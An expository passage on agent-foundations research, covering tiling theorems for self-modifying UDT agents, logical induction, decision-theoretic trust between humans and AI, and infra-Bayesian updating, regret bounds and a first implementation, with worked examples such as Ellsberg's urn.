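A reader of Payor's essay asked why the program should insist on certainty. If the first successor has at most a 1% chance of going wrong, the next 0.5%, the next 0.25% and so on, the chance that any successor in the endless chain goes wrong is at most 2%. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, which suggested that agents reasoning this way might tile more easily, but he gave no tiling result. Demski and colleagues give some tiling results for UDT and describe them as mathematical sketches.

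The counterfactual mugging, where an agent expects to do better if it commits in advance to paying Omega on heads, can illustrate their setting. Suppose a robot learns about the game in the morning, before the flip, and could solder a circuit into itself that would force it to pay on heads. Soldering is a *self-modifying action* because it fixes what the robot will do after some other observation. Each such action has an ordinary counterpart that looks the same from outside, which in this case is pretending to solder.

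An agent's *effective policy* is the policy that results from replacing each self-modifying action with its ordinary counterpart, writing in the responses that action would have forced, and repeating until no self-modification remains. If the robot's policy is "solder in the morning, refuse on heads", its effective policy is "pretend to solder in the morning, pay on heads".

The first assumption, Policy Fairness, is that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. It gives a short proof about UDT 1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once. Let π_m be any policy that includes self-modification, and let eff(π_m) be its effective policy. Since eff(π_m) contains no self-modification, it is its own effective policy. The two therefore have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness

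$$E_p(u \mid \pi^* = \pi_m) = E_p(u \mid \pi^* = \text{eff}(\pi_m))$$

Here π* is the agent's own name for its policy. So for every policy with self-modification, there is one without it that has the same value. This gives Theorem 1, which says that under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. The robot does just as well by leaving its circuits alone and paying when the time comes. A CDT robot would want to solder because it knows it will otherwise refuse to pay.

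The theorem shows that the agent has no motive to modify itself, but the agent might still do so if it is indifferent between modifying itself and staying the same.

Some assumption like Policy Fairness is unavoidable, because an environment could punish agents for not modifying themselves. But Policy Fairness excludes realistic cases. Levine's CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose source code is identical to its own. An agent playing against CliqueBot can gain by rewriting itself as a copy, even if it already behaves exactly as a copy would. An AI might also rewrite itself to do the same things with less electricity, but Policy Fairness implies that it gains nothing by doing so. The formalism also assumes that self-modifications always work and never form a cycle.

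Demski and colleagues object to Theorem 1 for a different reason. UDT 1.1 chooses every action in one calculation, so no agent in the theorem has to trust another whose choices it can't foresee, and the result therefore does nothing to satisfy the Vingean principle.

### Choosing one action at a time

UDT 1.0 is a better test because it chooses a separate action for each observation and is uncertain about what it would choose after other observations. It also has a reason to modify itself, since an agent that presses red twice in the red and green button problem would do better by rewriting itself to press green both times.

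Theorem 2 rules out these traps by assumption. Let π₀ be the policy the agent actually follows. Policy Coordination says that for any policy π and every observation o,

$$\text{if } E_p(u \mid \pi^* = \pi) \ge E_p(u \mid \pi^* = \pi_0), \text{ then } E_p(u \mid \pi^*(o) = \pi(o)) \ge E_p(u \mid \pi^*(o) = \pi_0(o))$$

In words, if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions must look at least as good on its own. The button example violates this condition. Pressing green twice is the better policy, but if the agent gives its other instance only a 20% chance of pressing green, green looks worth $2 and red looks worth $4.

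If Policy Coordination and Policy Fairness hold, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Policy Fairness implies that the effective version of π₀ is as good as π₀. Policy Coordination then implies that every action the effective version takes is at least as good as the one the agent actually takes, and none of the effective version's actions is self-modifying.

Demski and colleagues harshly criticise this theorem because the agent's trust in itself rests on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good", and the argument uses nothing about how the agent makes decisions. Their criticism seems right, since Policy Coordination assumes that no better policy is out of the agent's reach, which leaves little to prove.

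In Theorem 3, the agent reasons about its own decision procedure. The theorem has five assumptions, which the soldering robot can illustrate. The "best pair" below is the best combination of an ordinary action in the morning and a response to heads.

| Assumption | What it means for the robot |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | The circuit fixes the response to exactly one other observation and can't force further self-modification. |
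| Fine-Grained Fairness | Soldering is worth the same as pretending to solder, given that the robot will pay on heads. |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | Told only that its response to heads will be the one from the best pair, the robot expects at least as much utility as the best pair is worth. |
| Action Coordination | The robot is certain that the response to heads that looks best alone is also the one from the best pair. |
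| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The robot is certain that it will choose by UDT 1.0, though it may not know what it will choose. |

By Fine-Grained Fairness, the value of soldering equals the value of pretending to solder, given that the robot pays on heads, which is at most the value of the best pair. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the robot's best ordinary morning action, given that its response to heads will be "whatever belongs to the best pair". Action Coordination lets the robot replace that description with "whatever UDT 1.0 picks". The robot already knows that it will do whatever UDT 1.0 picks, so the condition adds no information and can be removed. Soldering is therefore worth no more than the robot's best ordinary morning action.

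This argument meets the Vingean principle, since the robot never needs to know what it will do on heads. But Faith in Joint Argmax comes close to breaking the principle, because the robot must know how good its future action will be, or overestimate it, even if it doesn't know what the action is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

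An unsigned note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the assumption by letting the robot's estimate fall short by up to some amount ε. The error carries through the proof, so self-modification looks better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. The note also argues that, under further conditions, a learning agent's average error shrinks to zero. This is limited reassurance, because an agent that makes one bad, irreversible change to itself may not be able to learn from it.

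Action Coordination should be questioned more than it is. Like Policy Coordination, it excludes the problem in the button case, where red looks best alone but green belongs to the best pair. Theorem 3 improves on Theorem 2 by showing how an agent could come to trust itself through reasoning, but it still covers only agents that have no trouble coordinating with themselves.

Limited Self-Modification is also a severe assumption, as Demski and colleagues admit. Retraining a neural network changes its response to countless inputs at once. They expect to weaken it a good deal, but think any realistic theorem about learning agents will still need some limit on self-modification, because an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself.

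Finally, the assumptions contain expectations inside expectations, because the robot has beliefs about what its own beliefs will recommend. Ordinary probability theory assumes that an agent has already worked out everything that follows from its beliefs. No real agent has done this, and certainly not one whose successor thinks for longer.

### Logical induction

Logical induction is the main model of a reasoner that hasn't had time to work everything out. The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, that is certain to lose money. That argument assumes a bookmaker who can see every logical consequence of the bets. Someone who gives a 10% chance that a distant digit of π is 7 will lose to a bookmaker who has calculated the digit, but that hardly makes the 10% irrational. Under logical induction, a reasoner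 only has to avoid Dutch books that are easy to find.

Each day, a *logical inductor* puts a price between 0 and 1 on mathematical sentences, as if each sentence were a share that pays $1 if true. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process proves more and more theorems. The one condition on the prices, as Levine states it, is that no trader that runs in polynomial time and has bounded risk can make unbounded profit. A trader runs in polynomial time if its daily computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

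Suppose an inductor kept pricing sentences of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents. A trader could sell a share in each one, collect 20 cents, and pay out a dollar about one time in ten. It would make around 10 cents a share forever, which the condition forbids. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents for digits that are hard to calculate. If the digits can be calculated quickly, some trader will do so, and the prices have to reflect that too.

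The same condition implies many other properties. The prices obey the laws of probability in the limit. An inductor learns patterns among theorems long before the proofs arrive, for example that a certain program only produces outputs in a certain range. It also develops accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs, which the nested expectations in Theorem 3 require. Most usefully for tiling, it learns to trust its future self. Its present probability for X, conditional on its later giving X a probability of p, approaches p. An agent using PA would prove every statement if it adopted the corresponding rule about proofs. The inductor avoids this problem because its trust is approximate and holds only in the long run.

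An inductor can be computed, but far too slowly for practical use. The larger drawback is that all these guarantees hold only in the limit, so an inductor may first make any finite number of terrible predictions, possibly including one about whether to launch its successor.

Combining logical induction with UDT has proved difficult. UDT compares everything the agent might have observed. For an agent that learns by thinking, the nearest thing to an observation is its complete list of beliefs on a given day. But an inductor prices only finitely many sentences each day, and a sentence stating the whole list is longer than any of them, so it has no price. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed adding prices for these longer sentences, chosen so that each day's change in belief counts as a Bayesian update on learning the new price list. However, an inductor can satisfy Eisenstat's equations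 by assigning probability 1 to tomorrow's prices being the same as today's, which gives any actual change probability zero. Further conditions are therefore needed. Demski and colleagues suggest some, but only conjecture that they would yield a tiling theorem.

### When should people trust an AI's conclusions?

Demski has since given these decision theory questions a lower priority, to model something closer to what happens in AI laboratories. In the newer work, one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and another represents AI progress. Both update in the ordinary way on what they learn. The question is when the first should trust the second.

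The definition of trust comes from philosophers' work on deferring to experts, which Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, apply to AI. A principal *totally trusts* an agent if, for every quantity X and every threshold t, learning that the agent expects X to be at least t would lead the principal to expect the same:

$$E_\pi[X \mid E(X) \ge t] \ge t$$

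E_π is the principal's expectation and E is the agent's. Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that, if the two want the same things, the principal totally trusts the agent exactly when, for every possible decision, it would rather let the agent decide than decide itself.

In Herrmann and colleagues' example, the world is in state a or state b, and the principal thinks each is equally likely. The agent assigns 80% probability to state a when a is true, and 90% to state b when b is true. A bet on the right state wins 1 and a bet on the wrong one loses 1. The principal expects to win 0 by betting on its own judgment. It expects to win 1 by delegating, because the agent would bet correctly in either state even though it is never certain.

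Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal can hand every decision to an agent that may want different things only if learning the agent's beliefs and values would lead the principal to share its preferences among actions. Trusting an agent with a narrower set of decisions requires much less. For example, *Local Trust* points out that one should use the weather service's forecasts to decide whether to take an umbrella, but ignore any forecasts it makes about share prices.

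Even within its subject, the agent need not convince the principal that its estimates are right. Suppose the agent always puts the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%, and the principal believes the agent is much too cautious, so that it always rains after a 60% and never after a 40%. The principal should let the agent decide whether to take a bet on rain, whatever the price. If the bet costs 90 cents and pays a dollar if it rains, the principal would want to take it on hearing "60%", but the agent would turn it down. Delegating is still the better choice in advance, because without the agent the principal's estimate is only 50%.

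Demski's *What comes with cheap math?* (2026) describes a project with Anson Berns to extend these results to logical inductors and to test proposed AI designs against the definition. Demski has worked mainly on positive results and Berns on negative ones. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to develop the mathematics and the proof checker Lean to verify it. Lean verifies only that the formal statement is a theorem, and several times Demski found that the statement was far from the claim it was meant to express. Demski is now rewriting the results by hand to see which of them are useful for understanding trust in an AI.

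Logical induction leaves an important part of the question open. Two inductors that receive the same theorems will end up agreeing about everything those theorems settle, but the trading condition does not force them to agree about sentences that no proof settles. Demski also wants the model to cover feedback on moral questions about which the humans are unsure. If some of those questions resemble the unsettled sentences, a human inductor would need a further reason to defer to an AI on them.

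Demski lists other gaps in the model. Its agents take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It leaves out self-fulfilling prophecies, where an AI's prediction comes true because people act on it. It also covers only outer alignment, the choice of what to train an AI to do, and not whether training would produce an AI that does it.

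## Infra-Bayesianism: reasoning when the truth is outside the hypotheses

The tiling theorems use the agent's prior to evaluate every policy, so they are of little use for an embedded agent, whose prior doesn't include the world it lives in. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making for such agents. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy developed it with Alexander Appel, who posts online as Diffractor. The theory's hypotheses describe only part of the world, and the agent picks the policy with the best guarantee.

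### Regret, learnability and traps

An agent that starts out ignorant can't earn as much reward as one that already knows its environment. *Regret* is the difference between the reward the best policy would have earned and the reward the agent earned.

Suppose a slot machine has two levers. One pays $1 on 90% of pulls and the other on 50%. Over 1,000 pulls, someone who knew these odds would expect to make $900. A newcomer who tries each lever 50 times, then stays with the one that paid more often, will almost certainly settle on the right one. The regret is about 50 × $0.40 = $20, or 2 cents a pull. With enough pulls, the newcomer can make the regret per pull as low as they like.

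A set of environments is *learnable* if an agent can choose a policy for each time horizon so that its average regret per step approaches zero in every environment in the set as the horizon grows. Some sets are not learnable because they contain *traps*, which are mistakes that no later behaviour can undo. Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors and can never come back. Behind one door it will get $1 a day for ever, and behind the other, nothing. If it takes the left door with probability p, its regret is 1 − p dollars a day when the money is on the left and p dollars a day when the money is on the right. These add up to 1, so its regret is at least 50 cents a day in one of the two cases, however long it lives. A theorem that guarantees low regret must therefore exclude traps or assume that the agent already knows enough to avoid them.

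### How a Bayesian becomes confidently wrong

A learning problem is *realizable* if one of the agent's hypotheses describes the environment exactly. In that case, a Bayesian's predictions about what will happen converge to the truth. If the problem is non-realizable, no general theorem guarantees this convergence, and more evidence can make the predictions worse.

Suppose an agent assumes that a coin has some fixed bias, with every bias equally likely, and that the flips are independent. After h heads in n flips, its estimate of the chance of heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). But a machine is producing the flips in runs that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. After 1,023 flips the agent has seen 341 heads. It puts the chance of heads at one third and is more than 95% sure that the true figure lies between 0.30 and 0.37. The next 1,024 flips are all heads, after which the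 agent puts the chance at about two thirds and is even more confident in that estimate. The next 2,048 flips are all tails. If the agent bets on every flip, choosing the side it thinks more likely, it loses about a third of its bets for ever. Betting on whatever came up last would lose only once per run.

Adding "the runs double" to the prior would fix this case, but the agent can't add every hypothesis. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Kosoy says that Bayesian agents hold a "dogmatic belief" that the world is computationally simple. They can only work with simple hypotheses, so they give these a total probability of 1. A world that contains the agent, or something able to predict the agent, is more complicated than any of these hypotheses.

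Two learners can also each face a truth outside their hypotheses because of the other. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe Alice and Bob, who play a game repeatedly and each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in H may not belong to H itself. If Alice uses one that doesn't, Bob's hypotheses don't include her strategy. Reflective oracles avoid this in some cases, but Kosoy pointed out in the interview that the agents have to agree beforehand on which oracle to use.

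Learning theorists usually respond to non-realizability with agnostic learning, in which they assume nothing about the environment and require the learner only to do about as well as the best strategy in a given class. This often works for tasks like classifying pictures. But Kosoy and Pathak report that agnostic learning usually takes an unmanageable amount of data in reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions affect what it sees next.

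### Credal sets and the best worst case

Infra-Bayesianism keeps the idea of a true hypothesis but lets the hypothesis be incomplete. Kosoy's example is an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered ones could be anything. A Bayesian can't believe just that, because a probability distribution must also assign probabilities to the odd bits. Even giving each a 50% chance of being 0 is a commitment, because the agent will then accept any bet on them at slightly better than even odds, including one from somebody who has worked out what they are.

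One infra-Bayesian hypothesis is the set of *all* distributions under which the even bits are 0. This set expresses Knightian uncertainty about the odd bits, meaning that the agent has no grounds to assign them probabilities. It is a *credal set*, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and closed means that it contains its boundary. When there are only two possible outcomes, a credal set is an interval of probabilities, such as a chance of rain between 0.3 and 0.45.

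The agent values a payoff f by its worst expected value over the credal set Ψ:

$$E_\Psi[f] := \min_{\mu \in \Psi} E_\mu[f]$$

It then chooses the policy for which this number is highest, a rule called maximin. In the earlier umbrella decision, carrying the umbrella was worth 6, and leaving it was worth 10 if the day stayed dry and 0 if it rained. If the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.45, leaving it is worth between 5.5 and 7. The worst case, 5.5, is below 6, so the agent carries the umbrella. A Bayesian who used the midpoint of the interval would leave it at home.

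An agent normally has many hypotheses of this kind and can hold an ordinary prior over them. The value of a policy is then its worst case under each hypothesis, averaged with the prior as weights. If the real environment fits one of the credal sets, the agent can learn this and exploit it without learning the details that the set leaves open. For example, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) describes a household robot that can predict objects fairly well with fixed probabilities, but can only give a set of distributions for what people will do.

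Regret needs a new benchmark in this setting. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) introduced a simple version of the problem, a slot machine with a credal set behind each arm in place of a probability distribution. Kosoy and Pathak describe it as a game. An adversary first picks a true hypothesis h* from a list known to the learner. In every round, the learner picks an arm x, the adversary picks any distribution P from the credal set h*(x), and the learner sees an outcome y drawn from P and receives the reward r(x, y). Regret over T rounds is

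$$R_T := T V^* - E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, y_t)\right], \qquad V^* := \max_x \min_{P \in h^*(x)} E_P[r(x, y)]$$

V* is the best guarantee available to a player who knows h* but not what the adversary will do. This standard is easier to meet than the best action in hindsight, which Appel and Kosoy reject because it leads to impossibility results. It also makes the agent less pessimistic than the word "worst" suggests. Several hypotheses can be true at once, such as "this arm pays at least 40 cents on average" and "this arm pays at least 60 cents". An agent with low regret on every hypothesis will earn, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true one guarantees.

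Traps remain a problem. An ordinary environment is a special case in which every credal set has one member, so the two-door example is still unlearnable.

### Why updating each distribution fails

Credal sets work well when an agent chooses a whole policy in advance, but an agent that acts step by step needs a way to update them. The obvious method, applying Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, goes wrong in Ellsberg's three-colour urn, an example that *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* also uses to study updating.

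The urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent gets 1. If not, the agent hears "not yellow" and bets on red or black, and a correct bet pays 1.

Let y be the fraction of yellow balls, which lies between 0 and 2/3, so the fraction of black balls is 2/3 − y. An agent that plans to bet on black gets paid for every yellow or black ball. There are always 60 of these, so the plan guarantees 2/3. Planning to bet on red is worth 1/3 + y, which could be as little as 1/3, so the agent plans to bet on black.

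Then it hears "not yellow" and applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set:

$$P(\text{red} \mid \text{not yellow}) = \frac{1/3}{1-y}, \qquad P(\text{black} \mid \text{not yellow}) = \frac{2/3-y}{1-y}$$

The first ranges from 1/3 to 1 and the second from 0 to 2/3. In the worst case, red is now worth 1/3 and black is worth nothing, so the agent switches to red. The switch lowers the guarantee of its whole plan from 2/3 to 1/3, even though the plan already allowed for everything the agent has learned. This is dynamic inconsistency, as in the counterfactual mugging, but without a predictor.

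Black looks bad in the urns with many yellow balls. In those urns the agent was unlikely to hear "not yellow", because it would probably have been paid already. Separate updating loses both facts, because dividing by 1 − y removes how unlikely the observation was and nothing records the payment for yellow.

### Affine measures and the infra-Bayesian update

An *affine measure* keeps track of both. It is a pair (λμ, b), made up of a probability distribution μ multiplied by a scale λ, and an offset b, where neither λ nor b is negative. It assigns to a payoff f the value

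$$a(f) = \lambda E_\mu[f] + b$$

The scale represents how likely the agent was to end up in its present branch, and the offset represents the expected utility from the branches that did not happen. An *infradistribution* is a set of affine measures, and its expected value E[f] is the lowest value any of them gives to f. The set must be closed and convex and meet some technical conditions, including normalisation (E[0] = 0 and E[1] = 1, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1). A credal set is the simplest case, with every scale equal to 1 and every offset equal to 0. Terms vary between sources. Brittany Gelb's introductory series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, for instance, uses "contributions" and "supracontributions" for the objects that go beyond credal sets.

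The update has two steps. Let L be 1 where the observation holds and 0 elsewhere, and let g be what the agent gets if the observation does not hold. The first step, as *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* gives it, changes each affine measure like this:

$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\mu((1-L)g)\big)$$

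The first part deletes the branch that did not happen and leaves the remaining probabilities as they were. The second part adds the expected payoff of the deleted branch to the offset. In the urn g is 1, because yellow pays 1, so an urn with a fraction y of yellow balls gets an offset of y. The two extreme urns look like this after "not yellow":

| Urn | Weight on red | Weight on black | Offset | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on black |
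|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No yellow balls | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| No black balls | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

The intermediate urns lie on the straight line between these two, so they can't lower either worst case. Betting on red guarantees 1/3 and betting on black guarantees 2/3, the same values as before the draw, so the agent stays with black.

The second step restores normalisation by subtracting E[0] from every value and dividing by E[1] − E[0]. In the urn this changes nothing, since E[0] is already 0 and E[1] is already 1. For an infradistribution H in general, the two steps together give

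$$E_{H \mid L}[f] = \frac{E_H[Lf + (1-L)g] - E_H[(1-L)g]}{E_H[L + (1-L)g] - E_H[(1-L)g]}$$

The first term in the numerator is the value, judged in advance, of a plan that earns f if the observation holds and g if it doesn't. Nothing else in the formula depends on f. So after the observation, the agent ranks its options as it would have ranked them beforehand, and it has no reason to abandon its plan.

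If H contains only one distribution μ, the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The terms with g cancel, and what remains is Bayes' rule:

$$E_{\mu \mid L}[f] = \frac{E_\mu[Lf]}{E_\mu[L]}$$

Suppose the agent knows that the urn holds exactly 20 yellow and 40 black balls. After it learns that the ball drawn is not yellow, the raw value of betting on black is 4/9 + 2/9. Subtracting the offset of 2/9 and dividing by 7/9 gives 4/7, the ordinary conditional probability of drawing one of the 40 black balls from the 70 that are not yellow. A Bayesian can ignore the branch where the ball is yellow because it adds the same amount to every option. With a set of distributions, that branch adds a different amount under each distribution, which can change which distribution is the worst case.

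The denominator takes the place of the probability of the observation. An agent with a prior over several hypotheses multiplies each hypothesis's weight by that hypothesis's denominator. The denominator measures how much the guaranteed value under that hypothesis still depends on the payoff the agent secures from now on. If there is no such dependence, the denominator is zero and the hypothesis is eliminated.

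### The cost of remembering what did not happen

To update, the agent needs to know g, and g can depend on what it would have done in the other branch. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), give an example in which an agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty about which of two environments it is in. In COPY, it gets a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads"; if the coin lands tails, it gets 0.5 whatever it says.

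Suppose the coin lands heads. What the agent should say then depends on what it would have said on tails, even though the coin didn't land that way. If it would have said "tails", the tails branch contributes 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" now makes the totals 1 and 0.25, and saying "tails" makes them 0.5 and 0.75, so the agent should say "tails", which has the better worst case. If it would have said "heads" on tails, the tails branch contributes 0 and 0.25. Saying "heads" now makes the totals 0.5 and 0.25, and saying "tails" makes them 0 and 0.75, so the agent should say "heads". These figures leave out randomised answers.

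Many economists would object to this because an infra-Bayesian agent violates the principle they call *consequentialism*, that only what can still happen should matter. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) note that anyone averse to unknown probabilities must in general give up either consequentialism or dynamic consistency. They asked people to bet on a three-colour urn before and after a signal, and most of those who disliked unknown probabilities broke at least one of the two principles. So people's behaviour doesn't settle which one an agent should keep. The case for dynamic consistency is stronger for a machine that can modify itself, because an agent that switches to red would pay, before the draw, to be prevented from switching.

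### What measure theory and convexity contribute

An agent that acts indefinitely produces an endless history of actions and observations. There are too many possible histories to list with a probability for each, and a single one typically has probability zero. Measure theory assigns sizes to *sets* of histories, such as all those with the same first week. It also allows the total size to differ from 1, which the update requires.

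Convexity helps determine when two hypotheses are equivalent. Adding a mixture of two distributions in a set to that set never changes a worst case, because the mixture's expected payoff lies between theirs. An agent can therefore add every mixture without changing any decision. If two closed convex sets of distributions differ, some bet has a different worst case under each. Infradistributions have a similar standard form, which also includes every affine measure that could never be the sole worst case.

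Convexity also saves computation. The first step of the update maps straight lines to straight lines, so it never creates new corners. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* uses this to store only the corners of each infradistribution. The urn's infradistribution has two corners, which are the rows of the table above.

Kosoy prefers a different view, in which a distribution is just a function that turns payoffs into expected values. An ordinary distribution does this linearly, so the value of half of one bet plus half of another is the average of their values. An infradistribution only has to be monotone, meaning that a better payoff never gets a lower value, and concave, meaning that a mix of bets is worth at least the average of their values. Before the draw, a bet that pays 1 on black has a guaranteed expected value of 0, and so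 does a bet that pays 1 on yellow. Half of each has a guaranteed expected value of 1/3, because together they pay 1/2 whenever the ball is not red. The two views are equivalent, but many results about probability are easier to carry over in the second.

### Older work on imprecise probability and robust control

Researchers used sets of distributions to represent uncertainty long before infra-Bayesianism. Isaac Levi named these credal sets, Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around them, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the maximin rule from axioms about preferences in 1989. Kosoy knew this literature only vaguely when starting out.

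Updating was already known to be difficult. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* gives axioms for updating every distribution separately. It also describes how Leonard Savage defined preferences after an event, which was to fix a payoff for the case where the event does not happen and compare plans that share it. That fixed payoff is the g in the infra-Bayesian update. Savage's sure-thing principle holds that the choice of payoff makes no difference, but in the urn it does. The agent should bet on black if yellow pays 1, and on red if yellow pays nothing, because in that case red guarantees 1/3 and black guarantees nothing.

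In *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a different rule, which keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability. After the agent observes "not yellow", the only distribution left is the one in which the urn has no yellow balls, and the agent correctly bets on black. But the rule keeps the same distribution when yellow pays nothing, so the agent bets on black there too, even though it had planned to bet on red.

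Dynamically consistent rules also existed before infra-Bayesianism. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) apply Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions, chosen according to the decision the agent faces. In the urn, dropping every mix with 45 or more yellow balls would be enough, since black then has the better worst case after "not yellow". *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends the approach to other cautious decision rules. Diffractor and Vanessa wrote that they could find no good update rule for a set of environments, so they kept all the distributions and attached a scale and an offset to each.

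Another solution is to restrict the sets. Riedel, Tallon and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Dynamically Consistent Preferences Under Imprecise Probabilistic Information*, show that dynamic consistency implies *rectangular* sets in their framework. In a rectangular set, any possible chance of the observation can be paired with any possible distribution after it. The urn's set is not rectangular, because a high chance of "not yellow" goes with a high share of black balls. Making it rectangular would mean allowing for an urn with 90 red balls. The agent would then consistently bet on red, both before and after the draw. But unlike an infra-Bayesian agent, it would lose the information that exactly 30 balls are red, and with it the guarantee of 2/3.

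Robust control, and robust reinforcement learning after it, also plan for the worst case over a set of models. The usual tool is the robust Markov decision process, in which the world moves between states and an adversary picks each move's probabilities from a permitted set. Appel and Kosoy explain that most work on learning in these processes assumes that each set is a ball around a known kind of centre, and that the agent trains in a simulator that behaves exactly like the centre, so someone must already have built an accurate simulator. An infra-Bayesian agent has to learn from the real environment which set applies, and whatever the hypothesis leaves open may react to the agent's past actions.

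## What infra-Bayesian theory has proved and how it performs

An infra-Bayesian agent has to learn which of its partial hypotheses are true in an environment that may be working against it. Appel and Kosoy worked out when this is possible in the repeated game against an adversary described earlier, using the same measure of regret and rewards between 0 and 1. A class of hypotheses is learnable if some algorithm keeps total regret over T rounds below a constant times T^p, with p less than 1, whichever hypothesis is true.

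### What makes a class learnable

Learnability depends mainly on a quantity called the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary reinforcement learning. In each round, a good agent should either earn nearly as much as it could or learn something. The coefficient measures how badly it can fail at both. For a fixed exchange rate γ between reward and information, it is

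$$\text{dec}_\gamma(\bar M) := \min_p \max_M \Big( V_M - E_{a \sim p}\big[f^{\bar M}(a)\big] - \gamma\, E_{a \sim p}\big[D^2(\bar M(a) \to M(a))\big] \Big)$$

Here M̄ is the agent's current estimate of what each action leads to, and p is the set of probabilities with which it picks an action. V_M is the best guarantee under hypothesis M, and f is the reward the estimate predicts. D is the distance from the estimate to the nearest distribution that M allows, so it is zero when the estimate already fits M. (Appel and Kosoy use the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how easily data can tell two distributions apart.)

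Suppose an agent estimates that each of two levers pays $1 on half of all pulls. One hypothesis is that the left lever pays at least 90% of the time, and the other is that the right one does. Neither hypothesis restricts the other lever. If the agent pulls each lever half the time, its estimated earnings are 40 cents a pull below what either hypothesis guarantees. The squared distance between a 50% chance and a 90% chance is about 0.106, and only half the pulls test a given hypothesis, so the expression comes to 0.4 − 0.053γ, where γ is the amount of regret that one unit of information offsets. The expression reaches zero when γ is about 7.6.

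Appel and Kosoy's version, the "fuzzy" coefficient, allows an estimation error ε and chooses the best exchange rate for it:

$$\text{dec}^f_\varepsilon(\bar M) = \min_{\gamma > 0} \Big( \max\big(\text{dec}_\gamma(\bar M),\, 0\big) + \gamma \varepsilon^2 \Big)$$

They then take the worst case over all estimates. Their algorithm picks its actions to minimise the coefficient, and its regret satisfies

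$$R_T \le 2T \cdot \text{dec}^f_\varepsilon + \alpha + 2T\delta, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\beta / T}$$

where β limits the total error of the estimates, α limits their total over-optimism, and δ is the probability that either limit fails.

The estimates come from a kind of prediction market, an idea that draws on logical induction. Each hypothesis is a bettor with some wealth, and the algorithm sets the odds so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A true hypothesis makes money whenever the odds stray outside its credal set. Since no bettor can win more than the total wealth, the odds can't stray far outside that set for long. With N hypotheses, β is at most ln(2N/δ), so multiplying N by 1,000 adds only about 7 to this bound.

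The market also needs a pessimistic bettor, who always bets that rewards will be lower than the odds imply. Suppose the hypothesis that a lever pays at least 70 cents on average is true, the real average is 80 cents, and the odds imply 90. The odds are compatible with the hypothesis, so the bettor who backs it makes nothing, but the agent expects too much. The pessimistic bettor profits from this mistake and so limits it. Ordinary probability doesn't require this extra bettor, because an accurate estimate there can't be over-optimistic.

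If the fuzzy coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and good enough estimates are available, the class is learnable. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm can learn the class. The regret bounds are loose. For example, when the coefficient shrinks like the square root of ε, the upper bound is about T^(3/4) and the lower bound is about T^(1/2).

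Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to robust Markov decision processes with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each. Their regret bound is roughly H√(S³AT), while the best earlier one was roughly H²(SAT²)^(1/3). One factor of H in the earlier bound comes from allowing larger rewards. Ignoring that factor, constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower only after about S⁷A episodes, which is 40 million with 10 states and 4 actions. The new bound therefore improves the long-run rate of learning, but a practical learner might never run long enough to benefit.

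The algorithm is also too slow for large problems, and nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √T in this setting. Because each episode starts afresh, the result doesn't help with traps that last beyond one episode.

### The first implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, which Aryal and colleagues presented at a 2026 workshop, describes the first working infra-Bayesian learner. At each step, the program calculates the worst-case value of every policy on a finite list, follows the one with the highest value, and updates on the resulting observation. In a check where the team gave it a single probability distribution instead of a set, its choices exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent.

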